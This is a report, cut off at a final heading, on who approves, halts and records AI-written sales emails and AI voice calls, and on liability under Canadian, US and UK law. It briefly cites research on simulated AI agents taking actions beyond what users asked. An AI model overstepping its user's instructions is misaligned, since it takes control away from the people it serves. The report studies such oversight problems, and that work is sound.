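# Human sign-off and accountability in automated outreach: who approves, who may stop the system, and who keeps the record

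## What is automated outreach, and who takes part in it?

In automated outreach, software writes, chooses or sends emails, texts or calls to people outside a company, without a person composing each one. Companies use it mostly to find customers. Older forms include the mail merge, which drops a name into a fixed letter, and the predictive dialler, which rings numbers automatically so that salespeople always have someone to talk to. Language models, the software behind chatbots, can write a different message for every recipient and hold a conversation afterwards. AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps. TechTarget's *How agentic AI modernizes outbound sales campaigns* describes agents that open the conversation, question the potential customer and update the customer records with little or no human involvement.

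With a mail merge, someone approved one letter that went to a thousand people. Now each person may get a different letter, so it is much less clear what anyone approved.

The rest of this report uses an example campaign whose companies and figures are invented, but the software features described alongside them are real. A marketing agency runs outreach for a company that insulates homes. The agency's system sends 4,000 AI-written emails and places 600 AI voice calls a day, spread evenly between 09:00 and 17:00. That makes 500 emails and 75 calls an hour, or about one email every seven seconds and one call every 48 seconds. Two reviewers check the work for seven hours each, a total of 14 hours of human attention a day.

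### How a campaign runs

A campaign starts with a goal. Adobe's *Outbound Workflows*, the manual for a product that drafts sales emails, advises users to state a specific outcome, such as booking a 15-minute call with a particular kind of manager. The advice matters because the software uses that statement to determine whom to contact, how many messages to send and on which days, and what instructions to follow when writing each email. For the insulation company, the goal might be to book home surveys with owners of older houses.

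The next step is to build the contact list. In Adobe's product, the user describes the audience in plain language, and the software converts the description into filters on the customer database and flags any part it could not convert. Other products also search for new contacts. HubSpot's *Set up and use the prospecting agent* describes an agent that monitors companies for "intent signals", such as a new round of funding or evidence that a company is researching a topic, and then suggests contacts there. Users can connect an outside data seller such as ZoomInfo, and they can set the agent to enrol contacts automatically, for instance when a contact views a chosen web page. A person can therefore be added to a campaign even though nobody at the client or the agency picked them.

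Before the first message goes out, the operator has to check that everyone on the list has agreed to hear from the client, where agreement is needed, and that no one on it has asked not to be contacted. The software may do little to enforce this check. ElevenLabs' *Batch calling*, which explains how to run a campaign of AI voice calls, requires only a phone number column in the uploaded list and leaves it to the customer to make sure the calls are lawful. In the insulation campaign, the client and the agency may each hold a list of people who have said no, and somebody has to combine the two.

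Adobe's software then gives the language model the instructions for that email, along with data about the person and their employer, the history of earlier contacts and recent news. The model writes a draft, and a second automatic pass compares it with a set of quality guidelines and rewrites it if it falls short. The checks that Adobe lists cover stray internal notes, requests for a meeting when no calendar is connected, the formatting of bulleted lists, and phrases that sound machine-written. None of them tests whether the claims in the email are true, so whoever approves the email has to check that.

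In Adobe's product, a user approves outreach by pressing a button marked "Approve and enroll prospects". The software sends nothing to a prospect before that. One press can cover many prospects, and it releases the whole sequence of emails for each of them, including those due days later. The software then sends the emails within the hours, days and time zone that the user has set.

When a prospect answers, the software reads the reply, checks it for a request to stop, and drafts a response. Products differ in what they count as a request to stop. Adobe's software treats "not right now" as an ordinary reply, while Salesforce's *Agentforce for Sales Development Implementation Guide* (2025) lists "Not interested" as a reply that ends all further email. If the prospect doesn't answer, the software keeps following up. Salesforce's agent writes the next "nudge" as soon as the first email has gone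 out and sends it after an interval the user chose, unless the prospect replies first, in which case an answer replaces the nudge.

Voice calls take fewer steps. With ElevenLabs, the operator uploads the list, picks a phone number and a ready-made voice agent, chooses a start time, optionally makes a test call, and submits the batch. Aircall's *AI-powered outbound calls* describes a product in which another program can trigger the call, and the software then dials, runs the conversation and logs the outcome.

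### Drafting for a person and sending alone

The two kinds of system are easiest to tell apart by what happens to an email that nobody looks at. It stays unsent if the system drafts for a person, and goes out if the system sends on its own.

Often one setting determines whether a person reviews emails before they are sent. HubSpot's users choose between "Review emails" and "Send without review" for the same agent on the same screen. Microsoft's *Set up and configure the Sales Qualification Agent* describes two modes. In research-only mode, the agent studies leads (possible customers) and drafts emails for a salesperson. In research-and-engage mode, it writes to leads itself, which Microsoft says can be "hundreds of leads at once", and passes the promising ones to a salesperson. An organisation can run only one mode at a time, and it can move from research-only to research-and-engage but not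 back.

Some settings fall in between and could easily be mistaken for full review. *Approval mode*, a help page for Reply.io's outreach agent Jason AI, describes two options. A person can approve every step, or approve only the first message to each prospect and let the software write and send the follow-ups. If the insulation campaign used the second option with one opening email and three follow-ups, a person would see at most one of the four messages sent to each prospect who didn't reply. The standard instructions for Salesforce's agent require it to schedule every email it drafts, but a salesperson with the right permission can edit a scheduled message before it is sent.

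ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* argues that an agent allowed to suggest a reply poses a different problem from one allowed to send it, and that a single label such as "human approved" hides the distinctions that matter within a workflow. Phone calls support this argument because they have no draft. The software produces its side of the conversation while the recipient is on the line, so a reviewer can approve the opening line, the instructions, the list and a test call, but not the sentences the recipient will actually hear. If the insulation company's calls last three minutes on average, about four are in progress at any moment of the day.

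### The parties, and what each can see and change

The *client* is the business whose goods or services the messages promote, here the insulation company. The agency decides how much the client can see. QuickMail's *For Agencies* explains that an agency can invite its client into the software as a guest and choose whether the guest may edit campaigns and handle replies or only view them. Vagadia's *Introducing Roles and Permissions for Agencies in Saleshandy* describes a similar choice between full and limited access. A client with view-only access may well read a bad email with its own name on it and be unable to withdraw it without calling the agency.

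The *operator* is the company or team that configures and runs the system. It may be the client's own sales department; in the example it is the agency. The operator sees more than anyone else: the list, the instructions, the replies, counts of emails delivered and opened, and the status of each call. It can also change nearly all of the settings, but a change may not reach everyone. When a HubSpot user edits a campaign, people already enrolled continue with the version that was live when they joined. If the agency corrects a wrong price at noon, prospects who were enrolled that morning stay on the version with the wrong price.

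A *reviewer* checks messages, templates, contact lists or samples, and approves or rejects them. Reviewers see what the review screen displays, and this varies by product. Adobe's screen shows the full text next to an explanation of the signals and sources that shaped it. Salesforce's agent ends every email with a line disclosing that an AI generated it, but the line does not appear when a colleague opens the scheduled email. The reviewer may be someone who was not hired to review. In HubSpot's product, the alert about a waiting draft goes to the person whose address the email will come from, and that person can switch the alerts off.

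*Suppliers* provide the AI model or the calling, texting or email software, and one campaign may depend on several suppliers. A supplier rarely chooses who is contacted or what the message says, but it decides which controls exist. ElevenLabs limits the number of simultaneous calls in a batch to half the customer's account limit or 70% of the voice agent's limit, whichever is lower. Microsoft's customers must ask its support staff to delete their sales agent once they have configured it.

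The *mailbox provider* and the *phone carrier* sit between sender and recipient, and either can block a message that everyone else has approved. Google, which runs Gmail, can slow a sender's mail, reject it or file it as spam. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes extra requirements for anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Once a sender reaches that level, the requirements apply permanently. Google counts all mail from one primary domain together, so the insulation campaign's 4,000 emails could unintentionally push the total over the threshold if the agency sends them from the client's domain on a day when the client mails its own newsletter.

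The operator gets little feedback. Google reports the percentage of delivered messages that recipients marked as spam, usually within 24 hours but sometimes later. By the time the dashboard shows a problem with Monday's emails, Tuesday's 4,000 may be on their way. A sudden drop in the spam rate can also be a bad sign. Once Gmail starts automatically filing most of a sender's mail as spam, few recipients see it in their inbox and report it, so the reported rate falls, sometimes to zero.

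Phone carriers look for spam in call detail records, such as which number rang which and for how long, and not in what the callers said, according to Built In's *How Do Phones Identify Potential Spam Calls?* A carrier might therefore notice 75 calls an hour from one number but not a false promise about heating bills. The *Consumer Guide* from the FCC, the US communications regulator, says that phone companies sometimes block calls with suspicious patterns before they reach the customer. Other suspicious calls get only a label such as "Scam Likely". According to DIDWW's *Spam/Scam Likely due to robocalls*, the receiving carrier or its analytics provider usually assigns these labels, one network may label a number that another does not, and legitimate businesses get labelled by mistake.

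The *recipient* sees the least of anyone involved, just one message, often from a named salesperson. HubSpot's agent can send email from the connected address of whichever employee owns the contact, and if the operator has chosen to send without review, that employee may not have written or read it. The message need not mention the agency. The recipient can reply, unsubscribe, report spam or hang up. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, recommends call-blocking and call-labelling services but warns that blocking may also stop calls people want.

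### Approving, stopping and recording

People often speak of "human oversight" as though it were one power. It covers at least three, and software makers hand them out separately.

Approving content means deciding that it may go out. An approval is called a sign-off here when it is on record and comes from a named person who had the authority to refuse. Adobe's *Descriptions of Role Permissions* lists "Approve Email" separately from the permission to delete emails, so an administrator can grant either one without the other.

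Stop authority is the right to halt the system, including messages that someone has already approved, without first getting another person's permission. Even junior staff or people not directly involved in the outreach can have it. AiSDR's *Which User Roles Are Available?* describes a "Campaign Viewer" who cannot create or edit a campaign but can start and stop one. In a shared Adobe campaign, each salesperson can pause only the prospects they enrolled. At HubSpot, users with permission to change billing can pause the agent's use of credits, the units that pay for its drafting, which comes close to giving the accounts department stop authority.

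Recording means deciding what the system logs, keeping the log, and controlling who reads it. Software logs a great deal by default, such as the fact that an email was sent at 10:14, but a decision record has to state who decided what, when, on what information, and what followed. Some useful detail is logged only if someone chooses to log it during set-up. Salesforce, for example, tells customers who want to audit individual exchanges later to turn on a setting that adds conversation data to the event logs. If they skip that step, an investigator can find out less months later.

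In the insulation campaign, suppose that at 14:00 a reviewer at the agency opens a draft offering a discount that the client ended last month. She can approve or reject drafts, so she rejects it. She suspects that she and her colleague approved similar drafts that morning and that some are still waiting to be sent. Only the campaign manager can halt sending, and he is in a meeting at another client's office. A systems administrator keeps the log of which emails carried the offer and who approved them, but cannot approve or stop emails. If the reviewer needs half an hour to reach the manager, the system will send another 250 emails in the meantime.

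## Who answers in law for a message no person wrote?

Suppose a homeowner receives one of those 250 emails, books a survey and asks for the expired discount. Nobody at the insulation company or the agency wrote the sentence that promised it, although a reviewer may have approved it. If anyone owes her the discount, it is one of the companies, because the language model is not a legal person and owns nothing.

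A Canadian traveller made a similar claim and won in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved families. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a web page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the refund within days. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

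Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

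That settled whose statement it was, but Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This requires a false or misleading statement, a duty of care to the person who received it, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

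On this reasoning, the insulation company cannot disown the discount email just because software wrote it. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, but that argument depends on what the reviewers did, how many drafts they read and whether anyone told the system that the offer had ended.

The decision has little force as precedent. It is "not a court decision", as Business Law Today concedes, so no court has to follow it. Air Canada also argued its case poorly. It never explained why a company should escape liability for its representatives, and it relied on contract terms that it failed to put in evidence. An airline that produced those terms might do better. The tribunal's rejection of the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity has more support, because lawyers elsewhere reason the same way. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary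 of the common law that US courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

Air Canada ran its own chatbot on its own website, but the insulation company hired an agency whose system sent the email. The homeowner therefore has to show that the agency was speaking for the company.

### Calls, texts and emails in the United States

Rivers could calculate Moffatt's loss from the price of the flights, but people who receive an unwanted sales call usually have no loss that a tribunal could calculate. Congress addressed this in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) by giving recipients a fixed sum for each unlawful call.

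Under Section 227(b), a company needs the recipient's prior consent to call with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" or to call a mobile phone with an automatic dialling system. A single unlawful call is grounds for a lawsuit.

Section 227(c) is about whom a company calls. It underlies the national Do Not Call Registry and the list that every telemarketer must keep of people who have asked it to stop. *Hossfeld v. Allstate Insurance Co* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, quotes the provision that lets a person sue after more than one call in twelve months "by or on behalf of the same entity". The company has a defence if it set up reasonable procedures, with due care, to prevent such calls. Section 227(b) has no equivalent defence, so a company that called with an artificial voice and without consent cannot defend itself by showing that it had good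 procedures.

In February 2024, a few weeks after voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating President Biden's voice, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" within the meaning of section 227(b). The FCC interpreted words that had been in the Act since 1991 instead of writing a new rule for AI. This brought AI calls under the existing requirements, including the FCC's own rule that consent to sales calls of this kind must be in writing.

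Under either section, a recipient can claim $500 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. A judge may raise the award to as much as $1,500 per violation if the company broke the law knowingly or wilfully. If the agency placed all 600 of a day's AI calls without consent, the claims would total $300,000 to $900,000, or $37,500 to $112,500 for each hour of calling. Few people will hire a lawyer over $500, so in practice these totals depend on a class action, in which one recipient sues on behalf of all the others.

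They also depend on judges agreeing with the FCC about AI voices. Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”* says that people on both sides of TCPA lawsuits often treated the FCC's interpretations as effectively controlling. Then, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute about advertising faxes, the Supreme Court held that trial judges must interpret the Act themselves, giving the FCC's reading respect but remaining free to reject it.

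Some have already done so. Mondaq's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Maryland refused to apply the FCC's requirement of written consent, holding that the Act requires only "prior express consent". The judge also decertified the class, so its members could no longer sue together. The ruling could matter a great deal for the insulation campaign, because a homeowner who agreed to AI calls over the phone but never signed anything has consented under the judge's reading but not under the FCC's.

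The ruling on AI voices looks harder to challenge. A defendant would have to persuade a judge that a voice produced entirely by software is not artificial. The Act says "artificial or prerecorded", so "artificial" must cover something that "prerecorded" does not. That weakens an argument the defendant might make, that Congress in 1991 had recordings and robotic monotones in mind, not software that listens and replies.

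A ruling on text messages shows how far judges may go on their own. On 14 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that a text is not a "telephone call" under the Do Not Call provision. Foley & Lardner's *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision* (2026) describes it as the first appellate ruling on that question since *McLaughlin*. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the judges relied partly on the plain meaning of the words when Congress enacted them. In those three states, someone who has told a company to stop texting can no longer sue under that provision if the texts continue.

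In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, had treated a text as a "call" in *Howard v. Republican National Committee*. *Seventh Circuit Narrows TCPA Liability for Marketing Texts* (Hays and Dickey, 2026) describes a resulting split between the circuits. A judge could agree with both rulings, however, because the Ninth Circuit was interpreting "any call" in section 227(b) and the Seventh was interpreting "telephone call" in section 227(c)(5). The recipient in *Howard* still lost because, according to Mondaq, he had to press play on the video in the text, so the sender had not begun the call with a recorded voice. Section 227(b) has also been hard to use against companies that text people from a chosen list since *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court gave "automatic dialling system" a narrow meaning.

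If the agency replaced its calls with AI-written texts, it would avoid one kind of claim in three states but face an unsettled question in most others. *Steidinger* doesn't help the agency with the 600 voice calls, because they are telephone calls under any reading.

The 4,000 emails fall under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, not the TCPA. Regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers can enforce the Act, but ordinary recipients cannot. It applies to whoever "initiates" a commercial email, which Congress defined to include paying or inducing someone else to send it. The agency and the insulation company can therefore both count as having initiated the same email.

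### When a client answers for somebody else's calls

The client's position is less straightforward with calls. The company that places an unlawful call is directly liable for it. A seller may be vicariously liable, which means legally responsible for a wrong committed by someone acting on its behalf. US courts use the general law of agency to decide when this applies, an approach the FCC endorsed in 2013 in a ruling about Dish Network's dealers. In agency law, "agent" doesn't refer to AI agents but to a person or company that acts for another, called the principal.

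A recipient can connect the principal to the call in three ways.

An agent has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, because of what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act as it does. The principal may give this authority expressly or by implication. If the insulation company signs a contract for 600 AI calls a day, the agency has express actual authority to place them.

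*Apparent authority* requires the recipient to reasonably believe that the caller speaks for the principal, and to believe it because of something the principal did. The caller's own word is not enough, because otherwise any fraudster could make a company liable by mentioning its name.

*Ratification* happens after the act, when the principal learns what was done in its name and adopts it, for example by knowingly keeping the benefit. If the insulation company discovered that the agency had called people without consent, then sold insulation to the ones who had booked surveys, those customers could argue that the company had ratified the calls.

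The Seventh Circuit applied all three to a long chain of companies in June 2026. Robert Hossfeld's number had been on the insurer Allstate's own do-not-call list since at least July 2020. Between November 2020 and February 2021, he received twelve calls offering Allstate car insurance. At $500 to $1,500 per call, his claim was worth $6,000 to $18,000. Neither Allstate nor anyone it had hired placed the calls.

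| Party | Part in the calls | Who brought it in |
|---|---|---|
| Allstate | Sold the insurance and kept the do-not-call list | |
| Fleming and Gilmond | Allstate insurance agents in Texas, who wanted leads | Allstate |
| Transfer Kings | Agreed to call people and pass on those who were interested | Fleming and Gilmond |
| Atlantic | Placed the twelve calls | Transfer Kings, without telling the agents or Allstate |
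| KP Leads | Sold the list of numbers and vouched that everyone on it had consented | Atlantic |

In 2024 the trial judge, Joan Gottschall, held Allstate liable. Allstate allowed its agents to hire telemarketers if they followed its do-not-call policy. The agents had hired Transfer Kings and, in her view, controlled it. Manatt's *Allstate Faces Liability For Agents' Calls* quotes the facts she relied on: Fleming and Gilmond paid for a certain number of leads, chose Texas as the market, set filters such as age and accident history, and had the right to approve the script. Nobody had forbidden Transfer Kings to subcontract. Transfer Kings and Atlantic were therefore both Allstate's subagents, and Allstate was liable for both.

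The Seventh Circuit reversed the district judge's decision. Judge Amy St. Eve's opinion requires "appointing authority at each level", in the central sentence quoted by Maatman, Riley and Garippo in *Unanimous Seventh Circuit Panel Limits TCPA Liability For Downstream Telemarketers*. Allstate had probably authorised Fleming and Gilmond to hire Transfer Kings, but it had never authorised Transfer Kings to hire anybody. Allstate did not know Transfer Kings existed until Hossfeld sued.

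The two courts disagreed about whether silence on subcontracting could authorise it. Judge Gottschall noted that no contract or custom stopped Transfer Kings from subcontracting. The appeals court considered that irrelevant. *Court Finds Insurer Not Liable for TCPA Subagent's Violation* (Sampen, 2026) summarises its view that agency is not the default and somebody has to create it. Hossfeld pointed to Allstate's contracts with its agents, which mentioned outside suppliers and required them to obey the law. The court replied that this language concerned whom the agents could hire, and that Transfer Kings had no contract with Allstate.

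The apparent authority argument failed because Allstate had done nothing that could have led Hossfeld to believe Atlantic spoke for it, and because he had not relied on any such belief. Sampen adds that Hossfeld sometimes gave a false identity and feigned interest in insurance to attract the calls, which would have weakened his case.

Hossfeld argued that Allstate had ratified the calls because it issued hundreds of policies as a result of them. National Law Review's *Are You in Good Hands?* (2026) explains that the court was not persuaded because the Act gives each person a claim over the calls he or she received, and Hossfeld never bought a policy, so Allstate had gained nothing from the calls to him. Allstate also had not ratified the calls by doing nothing, since when it learned of them it traced them to Transfer Kings, investigated, and within a few months barred its agents from using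 either company.

These accounts of the appeal come from lawyers at firms that defend companies, and National Law Review's ends with an offer of the firm's services. They agree on what the court decided, but their enthusiasm for the ruling is less reliable. The ruling is narrower than the phrase "downstream telemarketers" suggests, because the chain of authority broke between Transfer Kings and Atlantic. Maatman and colleagues accept that the agents probably could hire Transfer Kings on Allstate's behalf. If Transfer Kings had placed the twelve calls itself, Allstate would have been much more likely to be held liable for them.

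The insulation company is in that closer position because it hired the agency directly and knows that the agency places AI calls. It might argue that it authorised only lawful calls. Allstate had also made compliance a condition, but the court's reasoning depended on the missing appointment, so the case does not show whether such a condition would protect a client whose own contractor broke the law.

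If the agency passed the calls to a cheaper call centre without telling the client, the client could rely on *Hossfeld*. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to make sure their contracts do not authorise several levels of delegation, which they call an "easy fix". It is easy for the company, but it leaves the recipient to pursue whoever is at the far end of the chain, which may be a small firm with no assets. It also means the client is safest if it neither permits subcontracting nor hears about it. That protection lasts only until the client finds out, because carrying on as before once a complaint has reached it begins to look like ratification. Allstate did well in court partly because it acted on what it learned.

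An earlier case, *Bilek v. Federal Insurance*, shows that a seller cannot count on having a claim dismissed early. The recipient alleged that the companies generating leads had actual or apparent authority from the insurer, or that the insurer had ratified their calls. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but Clausen Miller's *Insurer Potentially Liable For TCPA Violations By Claimed Agents* reports that the Seventh Circuit revived it because the allegations were sufficient if true. Hossfeld lost at a later stage, when he needed evidence. The companies hold much of that evidence, so a recipient whose claim survives the first stage can demand to see contracts, scripts and messages.

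Hossfeld also failed to turn his case into a class action. He could identify only 33 numbers from Allstate's do-not-call list that the same campaign had called, and the Seventh Circuit often treats forty people as enough for a class. At 75 calls an hour, the insulation campaign reaches its fortieth person in 32 minutes. Class size is only one requirement, and a dispute over who consented can defeat a class action, but a system that calls this fast will usually reach enough potential members.

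### Instigating calls in the United Kingdom

In Britain, Regulation 19 of the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 applies to anyone who transmits automated marketing calls without consent, and equally to anyone who "instigates" them. A regulator can therefore reach the company behind the calls by showing that it set them in motion, without having to establish an unbroken series of appointments.

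The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces these rules, fined Home Improvement Marketing Ltd, a Welsh company that sold appointments for solar panels, £300,000 (*Monetary Penalty Notice*, 2025). Between 31 May and 31 August 2023, an overseas call centre named 1 in 4 BPO placed 2,449,380 automated calls on the company's behalf, or about 26,000 a day. The calls opened with names such as "Energy Hub" or a "local energy advisor", so people who complained could not say which company had rung them.

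Only 274 complaints, roughly one for every 8,900 calls, prompted the investigation. The ICO then had to trace the anonymous calls to a company in Wales, using different kinds of record for different steps.

Call records from a telecoms provider showed how many calls 1 in 4 BPO had placed and when, but not who wanted them. To find out, the ICO searched the home of the company's director, Mathew Terry, and examined his laptop and phone. The laptop held a call script for solar leads and an invoice from the call centre to Home Improvement Marketing for 275 "bites", or leads, at £20 each. The phone held a message from Terry asking the call centre for that invoice and telling it which company to bill. In other messages he told staff in Pakistan which postcodes to call, and complained after one poor day that volume was "only 61% of target". When the ICO wrote to him, he confirmed that the company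 got its first leads from overseas call centres. He said that he could not tell how many calls they had made and that "no consent was obtained".

The evidence was unusually good because Terry was closely involved with both companies. Few clients will message their call centre about each day's volume, but the ordinary paperwork of an outreach campaign contains much the same information. The insulation company will have a contract, a brief naming the people it wants to reach, a script it has approved, and a monthly invoice. In *Hossfeld* the trial judge used similar material to find that the insurance agents controlled Transfer Kings. Under the British rule, Fleming and Gilmond would look far more like instigators than Allstate would.

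A client cannot shift responsibility to the seller of the list, either. The ICO expects a company that buys marketing data to check that the people listed gave specific and recent consent, and it does not accept the seller's assurance as a substitute. General consent to marketing, or even to calls from a live salesperson, does not cover automated calls. An assurance such as the one KP Leads gave Atlantic would therefore not have been enough.

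It is uncertain whether regulation 19 covers a voice driven by a language model. The rule concerns "recorded matter", sent by a system that can transmit "sounds which are not live speech". Home Improvement Marketing used what Terry called an "avatar", and people who complained described recorded clips that responded to their answers. A language model composes its words during the call, which is hardly live speech, but a defendant could argue that nobody had recorded them. The ICO did not have to decide the point. There is no such doubt about regulation 22, the companion rule for email. It also applies to anyone who instigates a message, so the insulation company, as well as the agency, could be liable for unlawful emails to individual homeowners.

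The fine came to about 12 pence per call. At the American minimum of $500 per call, claims would have exceeded $1.2 billion. No court is likely to award such a sum and no small company could pay it, but the comparison shows how differently the two systems work. The British fine goes to the government, and the regulator sets it by judging the whole episode, up to a limit that was then £500,000. Parliament has since provided for much larger fines in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

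### When directors and staff answer personally

Terry directed the calls, but the ICO fined his company. It had stopped trading in August 2023, and he applied to dissolve it a year later. An earlier company of his, Eco Friendly Energy, had instigated 6.7 million automated calls, and he put it into liquidation while the ICO was investigating. A company that has stopped trading or gone into liquidation may never pay a fine.

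In December 2018, the British government gave the ICO power to fine a company's officers as well as the company. The ICO can use this power if the breach happened with an officer's consent or connivance, or because of the officer's neglect. The power covers directors and people in similar positions, so a managing director who ignored warnings about the list could be fined, but a junior reviewer could not.

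The TCPA has no special rule on officers' liability, so American judges have applied general legal principles. In *Texas v. American Blastfax* (2001), a case about junk faxes, a federal trial court held that an officer is personally liable if he directly took part in the unlawful conduct or personally authorised it. Many later courts have adopted the test, though some judges have doubted whether the Act supports it.

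In the insulation campaign, the campaign manager, who chooses the list and starts the calls, is probably the most exposed under that test. If he starts them knowing that the people on the list never consented, he has authorised the violation himself. A reviewer who approves only the wording is less exposed, because an AI call is usually unlawful for lack of consent, not because of its script. She becomes more exposed if the agency also asks her to approve the list and she passes one she knows is bad.

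### Suppliers of software, lists and phone lines

Every company in this campaign needed a supplier's equipment to reach people, and a recipient who cannot collect from the caller may try to make the supplier pay. Both American and British law distinguish a company that carries other people's messages from one that helps bring them about.

In the United States, a 2015 FCC order set the test for who initiated a call. The FCC considers who took the steps necessary to place the call, and then whether anyone else was so involved in placing it that the law should treat them as having initiated it. For invitations to join the phone app TextMe, the FCC regarded the user as the sender, because the user decided to send them and chose which friends would get them. For another app, Glide, it regarded the company as the sender, because Glide sent invitations to everyone in the user's address book, in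 words Glide had written, with little or no control by the user.

By that test, the supplier of the voice software in the insulation campaign looks like TextMe if, as with ElevenLabs, the customer uploads the list, picks the voice agent and sets the start time. A supplier looks more like Glide as its product takes over those choices. A calling product that found and enrolled contacts by itself, as HubSpot's email agent can, would leave the customer with much less to decide. A supplier also looks more like Glide if its own staff write the script, load the numbers and schedule the campaign, because it is then doing the operator's job, even though what it sells may still be called software.

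In the same order, the FCC also took into account whether a calling platform had knowingly allowed clients to use it for unlawful purposes and whether it had helped them disguise their numbers. A supplier that has received hundreds of complaints about one customer is therefore in a worse position than one that has received none. After *McLaughlin*, judges are free to disagree with the FCC about when a supplier is liable, so suppliers' position is less certain than the order alone would suggest.

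The word "instigate" plays a similar role in British law. In *Microsoft v. McDonald* (2006), a man had sold lists of email addresses to people who then sent spam. The High Court held that instigating something requires some positive encouragement, beyond making it possible. The seller had given that encouragement by marketing the addresses for sending spam. A company such as KP Leads, which sells numbers to telemarketers and vouches for their consent, could face the same argument in a British court.

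Regulation 19 also forbids a subscriber, the person or company that holds the contract for a phone line, to let others use the line for unlawful automated calls. If the agency registers its calling numbers in the insulation company's name so that homeowners see a familiar business on the screen, the insulation company becomes responsible for the line as well as for having ordered the calls. Terry's suppliers had some sense of the risk. In May 2023 he and a colleague discussed a provider that had refused to issue more numbers to one of his call centres because of complaints. They expected it to refuse his other call centre soon, and the colleague was already looking for a different provider.

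## What does a reviewer's approval achieve?

A company that could face these claims will usually want a person to approve its outreach. Air Canada lost partly because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and having a competent person check the messages seems like reasonable care. How much the check helps depends on what the reviewer is shown and how likely she is to notice a mistake in it.

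### What there is to approve

An operator can ask for approval at several levels, and an error that is obvious at one level may be invisible at another.

| What the reviewer approves | In the insulation campaign | Errors she can catch | Errors she will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Booking home surveys with owners of older houses, by email and AI call | An offer the client cannot honour, an unsuitable audience, a channel that needs consent nobody has | Anything in the names or the wording |
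| Contact list | The day's email addresses and phone numbers | Missing consent, people who have opted out | False claims in the messages |
| Template or instructions | The prices, claims and tone the model works from | An expired discount, a forbidden claim, a missing disclosure | Anything the model invents for one recipient |
| Single message | One email as the homeowner will receive it | An invented fact, a wrong name, a tactless personal reference | Whether the recipient consented, and patterns across many emails |
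| Exceptions | Drafts and replies that a rule has picked out, such as complaints | Unusual cases that need judgement | Faults in everything the rule passed over |

The reviewer found the expired discount in one draft at 14:00, but the mistake was probably in the system's instructions. Correcting them before the system started writing would have kept the discount out of all that day's emails. A reviewer who reads drafts one at a time has to spot the mistake in each one, and she can only do that if somebody has told her that the offer ended.

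A reviewer can't tell from the script whether anyone on the contact list has opted out. Hossfeld's number, for example, was on Allstate's do-not-call list. Nobody can check 4,000 addresses by eye, but software can compare them with the client's and the agency's opt-out lists in seconds. A person's approval is therefore most useful for confirming that the software compared the right lists and that the consent records are genuine.

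Approving the instructions doesn't make every message safe. A model told to sound local may write that the company has just insulated a neighbour's loft when it hasn't. Only someone who reads that email, or a program that checks it against the customer records, will find the false claim.

Moving decisions to a higher level also saves work only if people make them there. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated AI agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action, another left the decisions to a model, and a third set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for categories such as spending money or deleting things. The share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in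 the group with standing rules than in the group that reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

The rules were weak because people avoided committing to decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them one at a time, and they then said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. An agency whose only rule for doubtful emails is "send it to a reviewer" puts off the decision in much the same way.

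### Why nobody can approve a live call line by line

A reviewer cannot approve a call in advance because there is no draft. Approving each reply during the call is also impractical, because the reviewer would have to hear the question, then read, check and release the proposed answer before the silence made the homeowner think the call had dropped.

Suppose the software speaks 15 times in a three-minute call. At 75 calls an hour, it produces 1,125 replies an hour, or one every 3.2 seconds, across about four simultaneous calls. The two reviewers could not even listen to every call afterwards, because the day's 600 calls contain 30 hours of talk and the reviewers have 14 hours between them.

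In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an imaginary AI secretary that handles dozens of letters and appointments an hour. If its owner approves every action, she loses the benefit of delegating the work, but if she only looks at overall patterns afterwards, she may be too late to prevent harm. The researchers propose that before the agent starts, she set rules, limits and conditions under which it hands over to a person, and that she later inspect what it did and revise the rules.

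For the insulation calls, that means approving the prices the software may quote, the subjects it must refuse to discuss, and the remarks that should make it transfer the call to a person, such as a mention of a recent death. Baum and colleagues argue for this method on philosophical grounds and have not tested it on real calls. Approval also covers only the instructions, so someone still has to listen to a sample of recordings to check whether the software followed them.

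### Reading everything, or reading a sample

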